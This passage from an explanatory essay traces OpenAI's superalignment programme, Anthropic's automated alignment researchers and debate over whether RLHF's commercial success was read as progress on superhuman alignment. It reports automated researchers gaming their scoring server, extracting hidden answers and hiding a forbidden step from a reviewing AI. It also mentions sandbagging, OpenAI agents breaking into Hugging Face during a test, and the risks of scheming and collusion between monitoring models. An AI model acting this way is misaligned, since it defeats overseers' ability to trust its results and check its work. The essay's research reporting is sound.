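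Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. More of the team's researchers left the company over the following months. By August, Fortune (2024) listed among the departures Schulman as well as Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu, who had all co-written the weak-to-strong paper.

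None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI ended the programme because its premise had turned out to be wrong or its research had failed. The team closed three years before its deadline, so nobody learned whether it could have succeeded in time.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Leike took the plan to Anthropic, where he and Kirchner co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Jiaxin Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The paper tested whether AI systems could improve on weak-to-strong generalization by themselves. Wen, its lead author, had also led the 2024 experiment with misled raters.

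Anthropic published the results on 14 April 2026. The team gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR of anything they submitted. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, similar to the reward modeling task where OpenAI had its worst results.

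For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The automated researchers reached 0.97 in five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model were right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling were 80 per cent, the human researchers' best method would be right 64.6 per cent of the time and the automated researchers' best 79.4 per cent.

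The nine copies did best when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps also made their results worse.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, works out how far to trust each weak label. Suppose the weak model says answer A is better, and it is right 60 per cent of the time on such questions. The strong model, before any training, puts the chance that A is better at only 20 per cent. The probability that A really is better is then

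(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

so training treats B as the likelier answer. The strong model then learns from these corrected labels, and the method repeats the calculation with the improved model's opinions.

The method barely helped when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training tools. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences were too slight to correct the labels. In the example above, if the strong model had no preference between A and B, the probability that A is better would stay at 60 per cent, the weak model's estimate. Wen and colleagues thought their way of asking the model for its opinion might have been too simple, and they tried only this one idea.

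The automated researchers' best method reached 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code. Their second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concluded that the automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so their methods might fail on others.

They also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak supervisor. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the scoring server returned a higher score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic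 disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

The test also gave the automated researchers feedback that nobody would have with a superhuman system. They could not train on the correct answers, but the server used those answers to show which methods worked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen a problem with an unusually clear measure of success, and that most alignment problems have none. It hoped that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to judge work on those problems.

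### Automated work on known failures

A larger study in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered only problems with a clear measure of success. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including flattery, deception and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Five automated researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one chip.

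The score rewarded methods that improved on several tests of the same fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80 per cent of the distance on two tests and none on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

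For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another test that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research, who could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed something, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would look good by luck.

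They found cheating in about 38 of the 1,601 runs they monitored (2.4 per cent) and excluded those runs. In some, the automated researcher submitted the same method again to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it hid a forbidden step from the AI system that reviewed its code. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught.

When the superalignment team started, Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. One was ordinary machine learning, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected AI companies to automate anyway. The other was deciding what to work on and how to make progress on confusing problems, which his team aimed to automate. He wanted an automated researcher mostly finished after three years, in mid-2026. By then Anthropic's systems could choose and test methods, but people still picked the problems and built the tests, so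 the systems' work was closer to the first kind than the second.

Chen and colleagues chose known faults partly because mistakes there are easier to catch. They cited Bowkis and others, who argued that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that people supervise badly, because errors can slip through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites further warnings. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that automated researchers can sandbag, doing worse work than they could without its being obvious. Another warning, from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is that alignment may be harder to automate than other AI research because some of its tasks are "unsafe to verify". For example, the only sure way to learn whether a system would seize power if it could may be to give it the chance.

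### Whether the premise has held up

Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments tested what poor supervision does to a capable model. They could not test whether people will lose the ability to supervise AI, because the setup assumed a poor supervisor. Plain training recovered some of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the model's full ability in almost every setting, so a model can outperform an unreliable supervisor. On reward modeling, though, it recovered little, and most of the existing methods that Anthropic tried in 2026 did little better, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of around 0.2.

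The automated researchers' score of 0.97 is also consistent with the premise, since they used a new technique and OpenAI had said that new techniques were necessary. If the technique had worked on Claude Sonnet 4, that would have been evidence that developers can do without reliable supervision. The trial was too small to settle the question.

There is better evidence for the worry in the announcement's footnote that models might detect and undermine supervision. Anthropic's automated researchers extracted hidden answers from the server that scored them, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 for a similar purpose. Both cases, though, involved automatic scoring rather than human judges.

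The premise is still untested on superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues suggested an experiment closer to that case, in which eight- or nine-year-old children would supervise the strongest available models and adults would judge the results. If the models also pleased the adults, plain RLHF might go further than its developers expected. If they learned only to please the children, that would be much stronger evidence for the premise than experiments with a small model's labels can provide.

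## Whether commercial success was misread

By 2023, companies were using RLHF to train products that people paid for, and an outsider could easily have concluded that researchers were solving alignment. One explanation is that people took ChatGPT's success for a promise that RLHF's developers had never made. Testing this explanation means separating four claims that people often run together:

- RLHF makes models more useful.
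- RLHF makes today's models behave largely as their developers intend.
- RLHF's success is some evidence that people will manage to align stronger systems.
- RLHF will be enough to align superhuman systems.

Sales are direct evidence only that customers find a product useful. Customers may like a chatbot that sometimes lies to them, because they don't notice the lies. A chatbot may also be honest because people can still check its answers, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence about a system whose answers nobody can check.

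### The InstructGPT announcement

Lowe and Leike introduced the InstructGPT models to customers in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published on 27 January 2022, about five weeks before the research paper. They wrote that the company was applying its alignment research to its product for the first time, after several years of work. They argued that GPT-3 was not aligned with its users because it had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a customer asks. By this standard, a model that answers a question is more aligned than one that responds with five similar questions.

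Lowe and Leike made modest claims about the models' behaviour. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 and wrote slightly less toxic text. It was no better at avoiding sexual or violent content, which both models rarely produced. Lowe and Leike warned that a model trained to follow instructions may also follow harmful ones, and said that getting models to refuse reliably was an open research problem. They also said that the training had aligned the models with the preferences of the raters and of the researchers who instructed the raters, and that this did not guarantee alignment with any wider group.

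Near the end, Lowe and Leike concluded that their techniques were effective at significantly improving "the alignment of general-purpose AI systems with human intentions". They called this just the beginning and said they would keep pushing the techniques to improve current and future models. Readers who knew that Christiano had started from the problem of supervising an AI system smarter than its overseer could reasonably have taken this as a report of progress on that problem. But Lowe and Leike did not mention superhuman systems, either to claim that RLHF would work on them or to warn that it might not.

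Two months later, Leike warned on his personal blog that RLHF "won't scale," but OpenAI's customers were less likely to read his blog than the company's announcements.

### Leike's optimism in 2022

When OpenAI published its alignment plan in August 2022, Leike posted a thread calling the path "very promising". But he and his co-authors did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. Someone who read the thread but not the linked plan would have learned that Leike was optimistic, but not that the plan was to go beyond RLHF.

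The title of his December essay, "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach", could easily have suggested that ChatGPT, then five days old, was the reason. Leike published it on his blog, and Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the opening, where he gave five reasons:

1. Recent developments had made AI systems look easier to align than they had at first.
2. His team only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than the team could.
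3. Judging work is easier than producing it.
4. The team could make improvements step by step and measure them.
5. Language models would become capable enough to do useful alignment research.

His first reason included the evidence on alignment that researchers had gathered so far, so he did treat success as evidence about stronger systems. But he gave at least as much weight to the shift toward language models, which RLHF's developers had not brought about. He wrote that a few years earlier, the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be training agents from scratch on games. Those agents would have pursued simple scores, such as survival or winning, and known little about what people value. Language models learn a lot about people from text before anyone trains them with rewards.

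He also warned that aligning systems smarter than people "will look very different" from aligning today's models. He argued that developers should have to show that each new system is aligned, rather than assume it is because the previous one was.

In the forum discussion *[Link] Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, none of the critics accused Leike of believing that RLHF would be enough. They asked what he would do about a model that hides its motives, and whether an automated researcher could handle the philosophical parts of alignment. One asked how the team would know that it was making aligned AI and not AI that "looks good to alignment researchers". Another expected that more work on language models and RLHF would produce better assistants for researchers, but not systems that could do the research.

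Leike conceded some of their points. He was less hopeful about philosophy than about technical work, because he could easily imagine an AI system writing a charismatic manifesto that was very persuasive and very hard to refute. He also said it matters whether a system's motives come from the reward model, which developers can test extensively, or from something opaque that forms inside the system during training. He was optimistic about testing both the reward model and the system's behaviour, but he did not say how he would test the opaque motives.

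### Altman in March 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reached a much larger audience in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published on 25 March 2023. He made the first two of the four claims and denied the fourth, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*.

Early in the interview, Altman explained that a model that has just finished training on text knows a lot but is hard to use, and that "RLHF is how we align the model to what humans want it to do". Fridman suggested that users enjoy feeling understood by the system, and called this "the feeling of alignment". Altman agreed. Here, "alignment" meant something close to ease of use.

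When Fridman later asked about the alignment problem itself, Altman stressed that he did not think anyone had discovered a way to align "a super powerful system". He said OpenAI had RLHF, which "works for our current scale". He then wondered whether RLHF was mostly an alignment technique, since it also made the system more usable. He thought people outside the field don't realize how much alignment and capability work overlap.

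This statement about superhuman systems is as plain as anything Leike or Christiano had written by then, and it came from the person with the most to gain by claiming more. But Altman also called GPT-4 the "most aligned" model OpenAI had released, and said he wanted alignment to improve faster than capability. Those remarks suggest that alignment is a quantity that goes up with every model, and someone who pictures it that way will naturally expect it to keep going up. The developers argue that RLHF stops improving alignment where people can no longer judge the outputs, and a product's record up to that point gives no sign of the change.

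Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper with Burns, argued in 2023 that far too few people were working on alignment. He wrote that RLHF worked pretty well for current models, but that everyone working on it widely acknowledged that it probably would not scale to superhuman ones. "Everyone" is hard to verify, and Aschenbrenner had a reason to overstate the agreement, because the neglect he was criticizing looked worse if the problem was widely accepted. Still, none of RLHF's main developers had publicly disagreed with him.

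### How much success can show

Christiano had said before ChatGPT that success could change his mind. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists what would make him more or less optimistic, including how much progress people made on alignment over the coming years, whether AI systems became deceptive, and how they responded to simple oversight. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that many recent developments had been "pretty favourable to alignment", and he has grown more hopeful since. So RLHF's developers did draw some conclusions about stronger systems from the models they had.

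How much the good behaviour of today's models should change a researcher's view of superhuman alignment depends on what the researcher expected beforehand. Suppose a researcher thinks aligning superhuman systems is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that if it is easy, today's models have a 95 per cent chance of behaving well. If the researcher expects problems only once people can no longer judge the outputs, today's models would probably behave well in the hard case too, say with an 80 per cent chance. Their good behaviour should then raise the researcher's estimate that alignment is easy from 50 per cent to 54. A researcher who expected serious problems by now might have given good behaviour only a 30 per cent chance in the hard case, and should move from 50 per cent to 76.

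RLHF's developers expected trouble to come late, with superhuman AI, so its early success should have changed their minds less than it changed the minds of people who expected AI to go wrong much earlier. Leike's optimism in 2026 is a partial exception, because the effects of heavy reinforcement learning turned out to be more manageable than he had feared a year earlier.

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, assessed the difficulty of alignment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He used a scale drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and landing on the Moon, to settling the mathematical question of whether P equals NP. Hubinger thought that if developers only had to train away faults they can detect, alignment would be no harder than the steam engine and they would manage. He thought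 it could still be as hard as the Moon landing, because the evidence so far did little to rule that out.

His reason was that people can still read what current models do and find the problems. Reviewers may want AI help with long transcripts, but only because there is so much to read. Researchers had met models that behave well for the wrong reasons, but those cases were easy too, since the models often wrote out their bad reasoning where anyone could see it.

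In early 2024 he had put numbers on three ways that training could produce a catastrophically misaligned model:

| Possible source of the problem | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | What he thought in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone | 5–10% | 1–5%, because larger models still showed no sign of it |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | Researchers have met it, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
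| Heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers have done too little of this training to find out |

Hubinger did not add these figures up, and the three problems could overlap. If they did not overlap, the total would have been 35 to 50 per cent, and his one revised estimate would lower it only to between 31 and 45 per cent. The success of current products gives the least information about the largest risk on his list.

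Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was more hopeful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, posted on the blog Windows on Theory on 30 March 2026. He argued that AI had already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep it safe, but that alignment was still improving, so developers had avoided a plateau that might have come "as RLHF runs out of steam". If he was right, one of the main worries of RLHF's developers had come true without the bad consequences.

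Barak and Hubinger may be describing different limits when they seem to contradict each other about whether people can still supervise current models. Nobody can read everything that thousands of running agents write, so human supervision has probably run out in Barak's sense. But people can usually still follow any one transcript they pick out, which is Hubinger's point. The first limit is how much people can read, and AI helpers can extend it fairly safely while people can check the helpers' work. Getting past that limit is weak evidence about what happens when people cannot follow even a single transcript.

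Barak's case also rests on using models to monitor other models, which works because researchers have not seen much scheming or collusion between them. He warned that if models did start scheming, it would be hard even to measure how well aligned they were. He rejected the idea that current alignment is good enough to leave the rest of the problem to automated researchers. So he thought the success was good evidence for stronger systems, but he did not attribute it to plain RLHF.

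### People who concluded that alignment is easy

Other people drew much stronger conclusions. The researcher Quintin Pope wrote *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) in reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky predicted disaster. Yudkowsky doubted that current machine learning methods would lead to AGI, but Pope thought they could. Pope also argued that advances in capability are usually compatible with existing alignment methods. For instance, developers can probably still use RLHF to train a network with a new, better design.

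This comes close to saying that RLHF will last, but Pope was replying to a different objection, that a breakthrough would make today's alignment methods inapplicable. Developers could apply RLHF to a superhuman system without technical difficulty, but the raters would still not understand its answers.

That November, Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control", which compared training an AI system to raising a child. Parents and schools can influence a child only through what the child sees and hears, and most children still grow up to share the values of the people around them. Developers can also adjust every connection in a neural network directly, so Belrose and Pope expected them to have a much easier job. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 per cent.

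They made this argument themselves and did not attribute it to RLHF's inventors. Critics replied that the comparison with people is not very comforting, since many people become addicted to things that hijack their sense of reward. They also pointed out that training can reward a model for tricking its overseer only once the model is clever enough to succeed, so a long record of honest behaviour may end abruptly.

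In March 2024 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that many of the standard arguments for expecting AI to turn against people are wrong, including some about models that learn to seek reward for its own sake. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about a treacherous turn, but a rater who cannot follow an answer may still prefer the wrong one, whatever the model's goals.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety work because he thought current methods would be enough, has come closest to making the fourth claim. But his "current methods" included everything companies now do, such as using well-behaved models to oversee stronger ones, which is far more than plain RLHF. He mostly credited training on human text, which he told Transformer gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values.

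Garriga-Alonso also accepted that no model is reliably smarter than people yet, and thought that a superintelligence with today's models' understanding of morality would be fatal. But he expected each generation of models to want a better version of morality than the one before, so their understanding would improve as they became more intelligent. One reader objected that a model whose values differ slightly from people's would have no reason to want anyone to change them. Garriga-Alonso agreed that his view was not completely proven.

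David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his mind the most. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if researchers made no further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had anticipated, and so inferred future safety from present success. But his estimate takes into account everything that might prevent extinction, and a superhuman system could do a great deal of harm, or give bad advice that nobody can detect, without killing everyone.

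A 2026 forum post, *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, fairly criticizes the more casual versions of this view. It says that Claude being nice and able to reason a little about ethics "just doesn't address the concern" that long training on long tasks will produce systems with dangerous aims. Its author also noticed trusting current models mostly because they are not capable enough to seize power, but still thought that the way AI had developed justified some increase in optimism.

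### The word "alignment"

Companies may be partly to blame for any misreading. Critics argue that when a company calls the training of its products "alignment", every improvement to the product looks like progress on controlling superintelligence. One forum post making this criticism, written in response to Hubinger's essay, is titled "Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment".

OpenAI's statements give the charge some support. Lowe and Leike presented a better product as the first result of alignment research, and Altman agreed that what users liked was "the feeling of alignment". By 2026 some writers treated the everyday meaning of alignment as the main one. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh told readers of an Indian business newspaper that superalignment is an extension of the traditional alignment problem. Christiano had worked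 in the other direction, starting with the problem of systems smarter than their overseers and arriving at RLHF.

When OpenAI named its superalignment team in July 2023, it gave the harder problem of aligning superhuman AI its own name. This made the difference from aligning current models easier to explain, but it also left "alignment" to mean what companies do to their products.

Christiano accepted much of this criticism. In a January 2023 essay defending his own work, he wrote that "we should reject a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" He wanted researchers to justify a project by arguing that it helps with an important failure, and making a chatbot more pleasant would not meet that standard. The projects he was excited about included training AI systems to give correct answers where overseers can't easily judge them, and dealing with failures too rare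 to show up in the training data.

He did not think the word was empty, though. Models trained only on text ignore instructions and write things nobody wants, and he considered these real, if basic, alignment problems that RLHF was useful for fixing. Another defence of the word is based on how much a system can train on a reward before the reward goes wrong. A summarizer rewarded for every word it shares with the article will soon learn to copy the article. A system can train much more on a reward model built from raters' choices before it finds a way to exploit it, and debate might allow more still. On this view, RLHF is progress on the original problem, though people can reasonably disagree about how much.

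Altman argued that alignment and capability are hard to separate, because better alignment methods make models more capable and vice versa. This is true of much of the work, but it is no defence against the charge. If the same training makes a product both better and more aligned, a company can describe any product improvement as safety work, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much effort goes into the problem that RLHF does not solve. Aschenbrenner tried to count in 2023 and found about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400.

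### Who misread what

Nobody claimed in the four public statements that RLHF would be enough for superhuman systems. Leike in his essay and Altman in his interview warned that the methods for such systems will have to be different or do not exist yet, and the plan linked from Leike's thread contains a similar warning. Later optimists based their arguments on human text, the developers' direct access to the network, or the chance to correct mistakes gradually. Critics who answer them by saying that RLHF won't scale are therefore mostly attacking a view that neither RLHF's developers nor the leading optimists have stated.

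There is better evidence of smaller misreadings. Aschenbrenner wrote that he used to assume plenty of people were working on AI safety, and he thought others still did. A successful product with "alignment" in its description could easily have encouraged that mistake. Some time after January 2023, Christiano added a note to his essay complaining that people overestimate RLHF's practical effect on how systems behave, compared with other training methods, and "misunderstand in all kinds of wild directions". He was talking about the models of the day, so people had exaggerated even the claim that RLHF makes models more useful.

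The thesis is also too favorable to the developers if it implies that they drew no wider lesson from success. Leike repeatedly did so in public, and his hopes for the next step depended on that lesson. The OpenAI announcement of January 2022 is the weakest of the four statements here, because it extends the good news to future models without mentioning the expected limit, which one of its two authors was about to publish elsewhere.

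People may also have wrongly assumed that a product that sells well must be behaving as intended. Customers judge the answers they see, and they would not have seen OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, because those agents were taking an internal test. Eight months earlier, Hubinger had called most current models "pretty well aligned", and he may still be right about the conversations most people have with them. But it has become harder to say that today's models behave largely as their developers intend when they work for long periods without supervision.

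Researchers at the companies are now blunter about the problem than they were in 2022. In early September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Singh reports that Pachocki hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had agreed on shared safety standards, and suggested building automated researchers to work on alignment. The same week, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI, Hubinger wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

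Amodei helped to develop RLHF and now runs Anthropic, which sells one of the most successful products trained with human feedback. But he expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than people to being more powerful. He argues that they then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing. According to Transformer, he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.
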